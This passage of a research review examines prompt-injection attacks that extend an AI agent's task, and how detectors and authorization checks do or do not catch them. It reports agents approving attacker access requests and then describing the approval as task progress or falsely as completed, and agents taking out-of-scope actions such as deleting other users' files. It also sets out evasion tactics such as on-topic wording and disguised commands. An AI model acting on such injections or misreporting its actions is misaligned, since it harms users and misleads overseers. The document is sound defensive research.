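| TaskTracker | 86 | 165 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 518 | 535 | 32% |

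Level 4, where the injection stayed on the user's subject, took almost twice as many attempts on average as level 3. It should have taken fewer if staying on subject helped attackers evade TaskTracker. But the assistant also had to find the right figure in a different email, which made level 4 harder. The number of attempts varied widely between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. The comparison is too noisy to show that extensions are harder to get past TaskTracker, but it gives no sign that they are easier.

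The assistant's own model shows more of the expected pattern. Abdelnabi and colleagues observe that direct instructions worked on Phi-3, while attacks on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the instruction hierarchy, had to appear to fit the user's task. They don't give separate success rates for the two kinds of attack, and the models differ in many other ways.

After the competition, they reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant call the email tool. They set the thresholds so that no harmless synthetic email triggered an alarm. TaskTracker caught 76% of the attacks with Phi-3's activations, 88% with Phi-4's and 95% with Phi-3.5's. Two versions of the text classifier caught 60% and 68%, and the judge caught 99%. On 3,688 attacks from a second phase with stronger defenses, TaskTracker caught between 90% and 99.8%, depending on the model. These results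 combine all the levels, so they can't show whether the budget attacks were harder to detect.

The emails that evaded detection were also less likely to trigger the tool call. In the first phase, 4% of them did, compared with about 19% of the detected ones. Biswas found a similar trade-off when rewriting injections to sound innocuous.

### DriftNet and the sequence of actions

TaskTracker needs access to the model's activations, which a company using a closed model doesn't have, while DriftNet needs only a record of what the agent did. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to generate 12,536 agent runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. A label marks each step as harmless, as the point where an injection enters, as hijacked, or as containing an injection the agent resisted.

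*DriftNet* (2026) trains a detector on these runs. Its drift hypothesis is that a successful injection follows a recognizable pattern in which the agent starts on the user's task, reads the planted text, and then takes steps toward the attacker's goal. A detector should therefore judge each step against the task and everything that came before it.

The data includes two kinds of run that should fool a detector that checks only for suspicious text. In one, the agent reads legitimate content that resembles an attack, such as a genuine security warning. In the other, the agent reads a real injection and refuses it.

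DriftNet converts each step's tool, reasoning, arguments and result into an embedding. It adds four features that record whether the agent's action involves an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and domains. A small Transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, processes all the steps together. One output classifies the whole run and another labels each step.

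In 1,722 test runs on tasks that did not appear in training, DriftNet caught 98.5% of the successful attacks. It flagged 1.5% of ordinary runs, 2.9% of runs with legitimate content that looked suspicious, and none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. In 98.7% of attacked runs, it found the exact step where the injection entered. The steps it marked as hijacked closely matched the true ones, with an average overlap (intersection over union) of 97.9%.

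The results for different attack patterns are more relevant to extensions. The baseline in the table is a simple classifier that uses features of the whole run, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

| What the agent does after reading the injection | Attacked runs | Caught by baseline | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the attacker for the rest of the run | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
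| Serves the attacker for one or two steps, then returns to the user's task | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| Continues the user's task and takes one step for the attacker later | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

The baseline did well when the agent abandoned its task and very badly when the agent took only a step or two on the attacker's behalf. We would expect this gap if a detector needs a large departure from the task. DriftNet mostly closed the gap, so a detector can catch brief departures if its training included them.

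#### What the detector may have learned

Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that these results support the drift hypothesis. The results show that the order and content of the steps carry useful information, but not that DriftNet relies on departure from the task as its cue. The outside copy would trigger DriftNet's contact features regardless of its subject, because it goes to an unknown address. These features probably help, since 11 of the 12 missed attacks consisted of internal actions that didn't trigger them. But they can't fully explain the results, because the baseline also counts outside recipients and still missed most of the brief hijacks.

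Detectors could also use another shortcut in the synthetic data. Each run takes place in an invented world with its own names for the user, company and contacts, and some worlds appear mostly in attacked runs. Knowing only a run's world is enough to classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly. DriftNet's text embeddings contain those names, so part of its score on whole runs could come from them. Its results on the step labels are better evidence because the names can't be used to tell which step in a run is hijacked.

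Recall was high for all six categories of attacker goal, from 96.1% for attacks that spread over several steps to 100% for those that send the agent down the wrong branch of a decision. For parameter manipulation, which should include changed details, it was 98.7% across 151 runs. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain caution that some goals became alike when the model generated the runs, so the categories aren't reliable. The step labels also suit changed details poorly, because each step gets only one label, while emailing the right summary to the wrong person serves both the user and the attacker.

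None of the categories records whether an injection was on-topic, but at least some seem to be. In one training run, the agent looks up the fees on a loan, and the result includes an instruction to send customer information to an outside address as part of the approval process. That instruction concerns the user's loan, but the data doesn't show how many other attacks are on-topic or whether DriftNet catches those less often.

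#### One added step in a long run

The test runs have between 3 and 11 steps, with an average of about six across the whole dataset. A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls for one request, and an extension may add only one more.

DriftNet's verdict on a run comes from the average of its step representations:

p = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Here h_t represents step t and T is the number of steps. A single unusual step has a weight of 17% in a run of six steps, 9% in a run of eleven and 0.5% in a run of 200. The dilution may be less severe, because each step can affect the network's representations of the others. But the design allows at most 64 steps, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test it beyond 11.

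Labeling each step separately avoids the averaging, but false alarms add up over a long run, as they do for text detectors. DriftNet's false alarm rate is 1.5% for ordinary runs of about six steps. At that rate, a harmless run of 200 steps would have about a 40% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

### MELON and the missing request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reruns the agent with the user's task hidden. The method is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request.

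The second run, called the masked run, happens before the program carries out a tool call. It keeps everything the tools have returned so far but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt that asks the model to summarize the content and follow any instructions in it. MELON saves every tool call the masked run proposes and uses embeddings to compare each call in the real run with the saved ones. If any pair is similar enough, MELON stops the agent. It keeps the earlier calls because the real run may finish part of the user's task before it starts on the attacker's.

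The comparison includes all the arguments for most tools, but only the recipients for emails and only the recipient and amount for payments. Those choices affect the result for the invoice, and the table shows what should happen if the model behaves as Zhu and colleagues intend.

| Injection in the invoice | Call in the masked run | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list sent to a stranger | Email to the stranger | Caught |
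| Unrelated file deleted | Deletion of the file | Caught |
| Outside copy, from a request that makes sense by itself | Email to the outside address | Caught |
| Outside copy, from a request that applies only to the email the user wanted | None | Missed |
| Wrong recipient, from an instruction to use that address | Email to the wrong address | Caught |
| Wrong recipient, from a false contact detail | None | Missed |
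| False total in the summary | None to the colleague | Missed |

MELON therefore doesn't measure departure from the task in the ordinary sense. It should catch an injection that copies an outsider on an email as easily as one that steals a contact list, provided the injected request still makes sense without the user's task. A request that depends on the user's email doesn't meet this condition, because the masked run has no such email to copy.

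MELON misses a false total for a different reason. The email goes to the correct colleague, and MELON ignores the email's contents. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded MELON on three models and found that 48 worked through the agent's written response, which MELON doesn't compare.

#### Paying a bill

The hardest case is a changed detail that comes with an instruction the user wants followed. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to transfer money to a stated account. The masked run makes the payment because of the instruction in the bill, the real run makes it because the user asked, and MELON stops the agent because the two runs match. If an attacker had replaced the account number, both runs would pay the attacker and MELON would stop that payment too, but it prevents the theft only by also blocking the genuine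 payment.

MELON stopped 9 of *AgentDojo*'s 97 clean tasks when the agent used GPT-4o. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions from outside content. Zhu and colleagues regard these cases as real security risks rather than errors, which is reasonable because the agent could not verify the instructions. But stopping the task is still a false alarm for a user who wants a bill paid.

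#### Results

Across four standard *AgentDojo* attacks on GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%, but completion of clean tasks fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Most of those attacks preserve the user's task, so MELON can detect an attack even when the agent continues that task. The attacker's goals are mostly unrelated to the user's task, but MELON's mechanism gives little reason to expect topic alone to affect detection.

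MELON gave GPT-5.6 Luna no protection against the rewritten cases from Chang and colleagues, which combined a condition with a changed detail. A study by He and colleagues also found that several defenses, including MELON, kept attack success rates low against fixed attacks but allowed rates of up to 50% against adaptive ones, in which attackers can revise their text.

### An experiment on extensions

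None of these papers measures how well a drift detector catches on-topic extensions compared with off-topic injections under otherwise equal conditions. TaskTracker's same-paragraph test controls for subject but involves no actions. The budget level in LLMail-Inject involves an on-topic action but differs from the previous level in difficulty. DriftNet does not break down its results by topic, and MELON uses a benchmark whose injected goals match the user's task only by chance.

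An experiment could reuse the two user tasks proposed for measuring closeness (emailing a summary of the invoice and adding its due date to a calendar), with the same planted request for an outside copy. In a third task, the user would ask the agent to summarize the invoice and send the summary to everyone the invoice says should receive it. Because this authorizes the copy, the third task would show whether the detector can accept the same instruction when the user wants it followed. Also running the summary task with the deleted file and the contact list would show which cue the detector relies on.

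Each detector would need a threshold based on harmless runs, including some with instructions the user wants followed. The experiment should also use runs of perhaps 5, 50 and 200 steps, and separate those in which the agent sent the copy from those in which it only read the request.

A detector that measures departure from the task should score the copy higher in the calendar task than in the summary task, and its signal should weaken as the runs get longer. A detector that responds to any second instruction should give similar scores to all three requests, including the authorized one. MELON should also stop the agent in all three cases, because its masked run never includes the sentence that makes the third copy legitimate.

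## Tests of checks on the agent's actions

Checks on the agent's actions compare each proposed action with the user's request, which MELON hides. Such a check doesn't have to recognize the planted text, so mild wording should help an attacker less. The result depends on whether the check asks if an action serves the user's task or if the user authorized it, because an extension can serve the task without being authorized.

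### Judging whether an action serves the task

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) proposed judging actions by whether they serve the user's goals, not by whether they look harmful. Their defense uses a language model in three steps:

1. The model extracts every instruction from each message, including implied ones. The user's instructions form a list of goals.
2. It scores each instruction in a tool result, each step the agent plans and each tool call against every goal. A score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much the item would contribute. Task Shield then adds up the scores.
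3. If the total is 0, Task Shield warns the agent and reminds it of the user's goals. If the item is a tool call, Task Shield also blocks it.

With GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of *AgentDojo*'s built-in attack from 47.7% to 2.1%, or 13 of 629 cases. It also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%.

Most of *AgentDojo*'s injected goals are unrelated to the user's task, so a good judge should give them 0. A request to email a copy of the invoice summary outside might score higher. Suppose the judge gives it 0 for the user's goal of summarizing the invoice, but 0.1 for the goal of emailing the summary to a colleague, because both emails distribute the same summary. The total is 0.1, and the copy is sent. Jia and colleagues chose graded scores so that Task Shield would accept the intermediate steps and reasonable attempts that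 agents need to make, but the same leniency helps extensions. Task Shield did well with one model on the Task Alignment Benchmark, but its prompt named most of the benchmark's unwanted requests.

For some user requests, the test rules out almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list, which includes paying an electricity bill. An entry added by an attacker would also pass the test, because carrying it out contributes to completing the list.

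### Off-task actions in computer-use agents

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their definition of an aligned action is stricter than Task Shield's. The action must serve the user's instruction and not somebody else's, have no unauthorized or unwanted consequences, and plausibly contribute to the task.

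Ning and colleagues collected 558 runs and had three people label each of 2,264 actions. The annotators found 1,000 misaligned actions, of which 562 followed planted instructions, 210 did harm without an attacker, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant. The runs with planted instructions came from four existing benchmarks and include only those in which the attack succeeded. Some of the other misaligned actions are plausible mistakes that the researchers inserted into otherwise normal runs.

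The researchers also built their own judge, DeAction. It quickly approves actions that are obviously part of the task. For the rest, a model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares it with the user's goal. The table compares DeAction with Task Shield and with InferAct, which infers a task from the agent's behavior and compares it with the user's request. All three used GPT-5.1 Thinking. Precision is the share of flagged actions that were misaligned, and the false-positive rates are calculated from the published figures.

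| Judge | Misaligned actions caught | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | 73.6% | 61.3% | 37% |
| InferAct | 70.1% | 56.0% | 44% |
| DeAction | 76.8% | 89.9% | 7% |

Task Shield wrongly flagged more than a third of the aligned actions, although its threshold of zero should make it lenient. Ning and colleagues had to adapt Task Shield to screenshots, and a single click is harder to connect with a goal than a call to a named tool, so this result may not apply to the agents Task Shield was designed for.

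DeAction caught about 90% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 74% of the harmful mistakes and 68% of the irrelevant actions. Ning and colleagues attribute the roughly 90% rate to the explicit cues in planted instructions. If they are right, part of DeAction's success comes from recognizing the injection, as a text detector does, rather than from comparing the action with the task.

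The cue was missing in one of DeAction's published errors. To replicate a research project, a user asked the agent to download a dataset using information from a document. Text planted in the document presented opening ten terminal windows as part of the download. After downloading the file, the agent opened nine more windows and repeated the download in each. DeAction approved this because the document called for it and it continued the download without apparent harm. The annotators had labeled it as following a malicious instruction.

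The extra windows are a task extension, since they add pointless actions on the same subject after the real work is done. DeAction compared them with the task and classified them as relevant. Its instructions make this error more likely because they exempt "reasonable tangential actions related to the workflow context". The user had also told the agent to rely on the document, so this case is less clear than the outside copy. Ning and colleagues present the case as a representative failure but don't report how often such failures happen.

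In live tests, however, DeAction cut successful attacks on an open-weight agent from 16 to 1 across 50 high-risk tasks with planted instructions, while Task Shield cut them to 11. On ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with DeAction as without it.

### Rules about additional tasks

At least in its main rules, *AgentWatcher* avoids the relevance test by counting any request beyond the user's task as a sign of injection. When the agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher uses a language model's attention values to find the passages that influenced the action most, by default three passages of about 210 tokens each. A second model then uses the rules, the user's task and the proposed action to check whether these passages contain an injection.

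On *AgentDojo*, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1%, while completion of clean tasks fell from 73% to 71%. Its result on *AgentDyn* is more impressive because the tasks there depend on outside instructions. No attacks succeeded, and GPT-4o completed 48.3% of the clean tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defense, so a broad rule against additional tasks can still leave an agent useful.

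AgentWatcher preserves this usefulness through exceptions for agents with tools. An instruction doesn't count as an injection if it leads to an action the user's task needs, or if it comes from a source the user named. For example, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the second exception covers any instruction in that email. The user in the invoice example also named the invoice as a source. The main rule would flag the request for an outside copy and the exception would allow it, so the outcome depends on which one the monitoring model applies. *AgentDojo* and *AgentDyn* can't show which one it would apply to extensions, because their attackers' goals are generic. The monitor also takes about eight seconds per check, so its developers suggest running it only before risky actions.

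### Serving a goal and having permission

An action's effects determine whether it serves a goal, but not whether it is authorized, which depends on who made the decision. Sending the invoice summary to the vendor's accountant might get a billing error fixed sooner, but the user hasn't agreed that the accountant may see it. Conversely, the user may ask for a copy to go to a manager who has no part in the work. The agent should send that copy even though it contributes nothing to the rest of the task.

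The relevance test is also easier to manipulate, because a judge has to estimate an action's usefulness from circumstances that the attacker partly writes. An invoice can include a reason for the copy, just as the targeted distractors in the Task Alignment Benchmark gave a reason for listing software packages. An authorization test checks whether the user decided on the action, and nothing in the invoice can supply that decision.

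*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) states that outside content may lead an agent to propose a tool call but does not authorize that call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same distinction to Task Shield, describing the defense's check as a test of relevance, not an independent grant of authority.

A relevance test remains useful for routine steps, such as opening a file the agent has to summarize, because users almost never authorize these steps explicitly. An authorization test therefore works best for a limited set of sensitive actions, such as payments, messages to other people and grants of access.

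### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

A defense can also determine which actions the task needs before the agent receives any untrusted text. CaMeL is the best-known example. It uses two language models and an interpreter (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, the interpreter passes the document to a second, quarantined model, which returns a value but can't give the planner instructions.

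For the invoice, the program would fetch the text, have the quarantined model summarize it, and email the summary to the colleague. The planted request to send a copy outside reaches only the quarantined model, so it may affect the summary's wording but can't add another email to the program. The attempts to delete a file and steal the contact list fail for the same reason. The defense doesn't depend on whether the extra action seems relevant to the task, so an extension has no advantage over a hijacking.

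Untrusted text can still influence which branch of the program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately and schedules others for later, a false due date can trigger immediate payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering and notes that the attacker can choose only among branches the planner has already written.

#### What happens to a changed detail

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that an attacker can do some damage even when the agent follows its plan exactly, by altering the values the quarantined model extracts. CaMeL addresses this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

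If the user typed the colleague's address, the invoice can't change it. If the program has to get the address from the invoice, the address carries an untrusted tag. CaMeL's email policy, as *AgentWatcher* quotes it, requires recipients to come from the user, so it blocks the attacker's address but would also block a genuine one.

This protection depends on which values the policy covers. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the program takes a recipient from an untrusted email. The policy requires only the subject and body to be trusted, so the message goes out even though its recipient is still tagged untrusted.

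CaMeL also lets a false invoice total through. Its email policy checks whether the recipient may read the body but doesn't check the body's accuracy. The colleague is allowed to read the summary, so CaMeL allows the email with the wrong total.

#### A benchmark of changed details

*Beyond Instruction Override* tested this weakness with five models. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes reasons to refund $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so a check on which tools it uses can't detect the higher amount.

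| Defense | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| DRIFT, only removing suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, also checking calls against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

DRIFT's plan didn't reduce attack success beyond what its text filter had achieved, and it prevented the agent from doing some legitimate work. Progent's rules about tools and their arguments barely helped. In a closer look at two of the models, DRIFT or Progent checked 173 proposed tool calls that would have carried out the attack, and they blocked 11 in total. All 11 blocks came from checks on arguments rather than on the choice of tool.

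ARGUS did somewhat better. It allows a consequential call only if the user's request or content it doesn't classify as suspicious supports the call. A well-written false claim can meet that condition.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, using policies that the benchmark's developers wrote for these tools. But its agents completed so few tasks that much of the security may come from the agents doing less. If successful attacks had fallen in proportion to completed tasks, the attack success rate would have been about 2.4%, not far above the actual 1.3%. CaMeL is poorly suited to these cases because the agent often learns the correct value only during the run.

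### The confused deputy

Authorization matters most when an action gives someone lasting access to an account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) studied two such actions in browser agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

In the first scenario, the user asks the agent to read a page about setting up a billing export and summarize the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page presents an access review as a required first step. The review page, on another site, shows a third-party application's request for access to the user's account, and its only button approves the request. In the second scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A note in the guide contains an instruction to register a webhook, which would make a service send the account's billing events from then on to a web address the attacker controls.

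Neither note contains an instruction to disregard the task. The access grant is a clear task extension because it adds an unauthorized action related to the billing export and leaves the summary intact. The webhook is less clear because the user delegated the setup work but never chose the address.

Hossen describes the agent as a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A caller could name that file for the compiler's output, and the compiler would overwrite it. The permission came from one party and the file name from another, and the compiler never checked whether the permission was meant for that use. A browser agent signed in as the user has the same problem, because the session gives it the user's authority while the page it is reading names the request to approve. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using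 AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection in general as this kind of failure.

#### Results without the check

Without a defense, the agents carried out the unauthorized action in all 73 attack runs (53 access grants and 20 webhooks). When Hossen replaced the notes with harmless ones, no agent attempted either action in 92 runs. The agents approved the requested permission even though its name contained the word "privileged". In their final answers, they reported the approval as progress on the task.

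The 73 out of 73 result applies to two direct, prominent notes, one for each scenario. In earlier tests on a different version of the pages, a less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with GPT-5.4. Hossen also didn't test an unrelated request for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the note's fit with the task contributed.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 in its prompt that only the user's task could authorize an approval or a change of access, and that page text couldn't extend that authority. The agent still approved access in 7 of 10 attack runs. It also failed to complete 1 of 10 approvals the user had requested.

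With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on the earlier version of the pages. Those pages used the standard vocabulary of access requests, and their code marked the planted note as untrusted. The model may have been responding to these cues, but the two versions differ in several other ways, and the margins of error are wide with ten runs per version. Still, testing a defense on pages that label the attacker's text may make it look more effective than it is.

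#### Checking the request against the envelope

Hossen's alternative puts the check in the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets an authority envelope, which lists the sensitive actions the user's task authorizes and their exact parameters. For an access grant, the parameters are the application, the account and the permissions granted, and for a webhook, the address. If the user asks only for a summary, the envelope is empty.

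The service compares each request with the envelope and rejects any that isn't in it. Page text can't change the envelope, even if it changes what the agent requests. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent still sent the unauthorized request. The agents often tried again, and the service rejected all 103 of their requests. In 73 further runs, the user's task authorized the action, and the service allowed it every time.

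A request can't match an empty envelope, so the 70 rejections follow almost directly from the design. A control with a non-empty envelope is more informative. The user authorized the right application for one account, and the page requested access for another, with no other field changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the page's request in 5 of 5 runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and didn't try to approve the request in any of 8 runs.

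The check can therefore catch a changed detail only if the envelope includes it. An envelope that specified the application but not the account would have allowed all five approvals. The tested version has a gap of this kind, because it accepts whatever permissions the service has on record for the request without comparing them with the user's task. Hossen acknowledges that a real envelope would also have to include the permissions.

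### Who writes the envelope

The webhook scenario shows the limit of this approach. The user asked the agent to complete the pending setup tasks and named no address, so the envelope is empty. The service would reject a genuine address from the guide just as it rejects the attacker's. Hossen acknowledges this, but the experiments never test a guide with a genuine address, and the perfect record on authorized runs covers only cases where users had spelled out what they wanted. The program that derives envelopes from tasks recognizes only two sentence patterns and gives every other task an empty envelope.

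The simplest remedy is for the user to restate the task with the address included. That is reasonable for one webhook, but not for a to-do list with twenty entries, where the task includes finding out what needs doing.

A model could instead derive the envelope from the user's request. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) reports results for PAuth, a system that does this. PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without help when researchers had refined their wording. With the original wording, it authorized 71 and had to ask the user about the other 29, so those requests left out something PAuth needed. It also asked the user about all 634 of the attackers' tool calls.

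*AgentTracer* (2026) uses a knowledge base to turn a vague goal into a more detailed authorization. This should work for steps that nearly every user would want, but it's less convincing for the vendor's confirmation email, which only some users would want.

An organization's administrators could also set the limits. In *Trident* (2026), they write templates such as permission for one payment, up to a certain amount, to a vendor already on file. A model selects templates for the task and can narrow them, for instance when the user mentions a lower amount, but it can't write or widen them. Any permission beyond those selected at the start needs the user's confirmation and must stay within the administrators' limits. A payment to a new bank account named in an invoice would fail, while the system would pay a familiar vendor without asking the user to confirm. A false amount below the limit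 could still be paid.

#### How much a stated limit helps

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, measured what happens when the user's request doesn't state the limits of the task. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each have an automatic mode in which a separate model, the permission checker, approves or blocks the agent's commands so that the user doesn't have to. In one test task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but doesn't say whose files. The agent tries to delete another person's files, and the checker approves the command.

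Yang and colleagues recorded 143 actions that went beyond what the test's answer key allowed. For 132 of them, neither the user's request nor any tool result contained the rule that the action broke. The researchers then added the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
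|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas defenses usually reduce one while increasing the other. This suggests that the checkers had mainly lacked information. Using a stronger model didn't have the same effect. When the agents reran the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

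Some of the remaining errors show again why authorization needs its own test. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one set of results, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An injection that extends the task by asking for one more email would probably look like a small risk too.

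Other errors occurred because a command contained only a job number, so the checker couldn't see whose job it was. Across ten model settings with the limits stated, adding earlier tool results reduced the share of wrongly approved job cancellations from 60% to 4%. But in an attack, those tool results could contain planted text aimed at the checker. Yang and colleagues didn't test that, and all the out-of-scope actions in their study came from tasks without an attacker. The stated limits also came from the answer key and were complete, but real users seldom state all their limits.

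#### Asking the user

When the envelope doesn't cover something, the system can ask the user, who has the authority to decide but may not have a settled answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) treats what a task requires and what a user is comfortable with as separate standards that can conflict. For example, a user may want an invoice paid but object to the agent accessing the bank account.

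After a check blocks an action, the agent may still suggest that the user take it. In 49 of the 53 access-grant attacks that the service blocked in Hossen's tests, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step for the user, usually in the attacker's words. In two others, it wrongly reported that the access had been approved. A user who trusts such a summary may give the approval that the check had blocked. Hossen therefore recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that developers treat the agent's summary as containing text from the page.

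## Incidents in use, and agents that exceed their task without an attacker

Researchers built nearly all the attacks used to test defenses. Case reports might show whether real attackers use task extensions, but most published cases are also demonstrations.

### A GitHub issue and a setup guide

Two of the six public attacks that Chang and colleagues classified fit the definition of a task extension. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is the primary source for one of them. The user has connected an agent to GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. The attacker opens an "issue", a problem report that anyone can file on a public repository, and plants text in it. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the planted text, collects information from the user's private repositories and publishes it in a pull request, a proposed code change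 that anyone can read.

Invariant Labs, a security company, ran the attack on demonstration repositories with Claude 4 Opus, now an old model. The pull request revealed the demo user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the program asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the attack works only if the user has turned confirmations off or approves the calls without noticing the attack. Invariant Labs also says that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss this attack, but it names no detectors, gives no figures and sells its own security tools.

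Chang and colleagues labeled the attack on-topic because the malicious actions take place in the GitHub workflow the user had authorized, but that label is debatable. The public repository held a simple game, and the user's salary has nothing to do with a game's bug reports. They held that using the same tool didn't make the bank transfer in *AgentDojo* on-topic, and by that standard this attack could be off-topic. It would then resemble the deleted file in the invoice example more than the outside copy.

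Two proposed remedies don't depend on that label. GitHub (2025) began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as login tokens, which probably wouldn't catch a salary. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. That rule would stop the leak even if the leak seemed relevant, but it would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories.

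The other attack targeted Claude while it was operating a computer. The user asked Claude to follow setup instructions in a PDF, to which the attacker had added a destructive command. Claude refused the command when it was written plainly but ran a version that disguised its effect. Fitting the command into the user's task was therefore not enough to make Claude run it.

### Two campaigns on live websites

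The security company Zscaler found planted text on working websites and described two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Mascellino (2026) covered the findings on 6 July in a news report of the same title.

In the first campaign, a site posing as documentation for a Python library contains a hidden claim, aimed at coding agents, that they need a $3 license key to fix an error. The site takes payment by card or cryptocurrency and generates a fake key. Buying the key is an added action, and it is on-topic because the page presents it as part of the fix. It is less clear whether the attack preserves the user's task, because the attacker has no reason to stop the agent from finishing, but a fake key can't contribute to a real fix.

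Zscaler gave its own agent a payment tool with no spending limit, told it to operate independently, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls its test results "measurable real-world impact", but no real money was at risk. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet has received payments, but they were larger than the site's price, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. The site also tries to sell the key to human developers. So Zscaler found a real attempt at something close to a task extension, but did not confirm that it had any victims.

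The second site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text is meant to make a model identify the fake site as the official one. If the user has asked which site is genuine, this is an on-topic changed detail, because it alters only the answer. But the text also includes an instruction to ignore previous directions, a crude sign of injection that an on-topic injection doesn't need. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the real one. When Zscaler didn't supply the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

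### The sixth quiz question

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained text that software could extract but a reader couldn't see, including a sixth question. Howard gave each version to Claude and Codex in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

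Both assistants solved the sixth question when the file contained it. Claude noted that the question was not on the printed page and said it had included the answer for completeness. Codex solved it even though it wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

The hidden text also asked the assistants to identify themselves, produce a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from a film. Both assistants accepted the on-topic sixth question but visibly acted on none of these unrelated requests, as the thesis predicts. But the sixth question also looked like every other question, whereas the request for the assistants' identity explicitly addressed an AI. With one run per assistant and version, the experiment can't show whether the question's relevance or its form made the difference.

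It is also debatable whether the extra answer exceeded Howard's request. He had authorized answers to the quiz, not to everything in the file. But he had also asked for a complete sheet, Claude told him about the addition, and some teachers would be glad to have the extra answer.

Answering the hidden question is extra work, but it involves no extra tool call. Chang and colleagues treat the final response as one action, so under their rules the question changes only a detail. They also point out that an injection that changes only content and preserves the user's task can evade checks on both actions and task completion.

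| Case | Topic | Action or detail | User's task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue | On-topic, but debatable | Added action | Preserved | Researchers' demonstration |
| License key | On-topic | Added action | Unclear | Found on live sites; payments only in a sandbox |
| Imitation of DeBank | On-topic | Changed detail | Disrupted | Found on a live site; errors only in tests |
| Sixth quiz question | On-topic | Changed detail | Preserved | Experiment with four answer sheets |

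These cases can't show how often task extensions occur or succeed. For the live sites, nobody knows how many agents encountered the planted text or how many acted on it. Published cases are also a biased selection, because researchers have more reason to report attacks that work and security companies benefit from alarming examples. But real incidents may go unnoticed, because a successful extension leaves the user with a finished task and little reason to investigate. Two of the six cases from Chang and colleagues were extensions, but this doesn't mean that a third of attacks are, because they chose cases that differed from one another.

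### Coding agents that do too much

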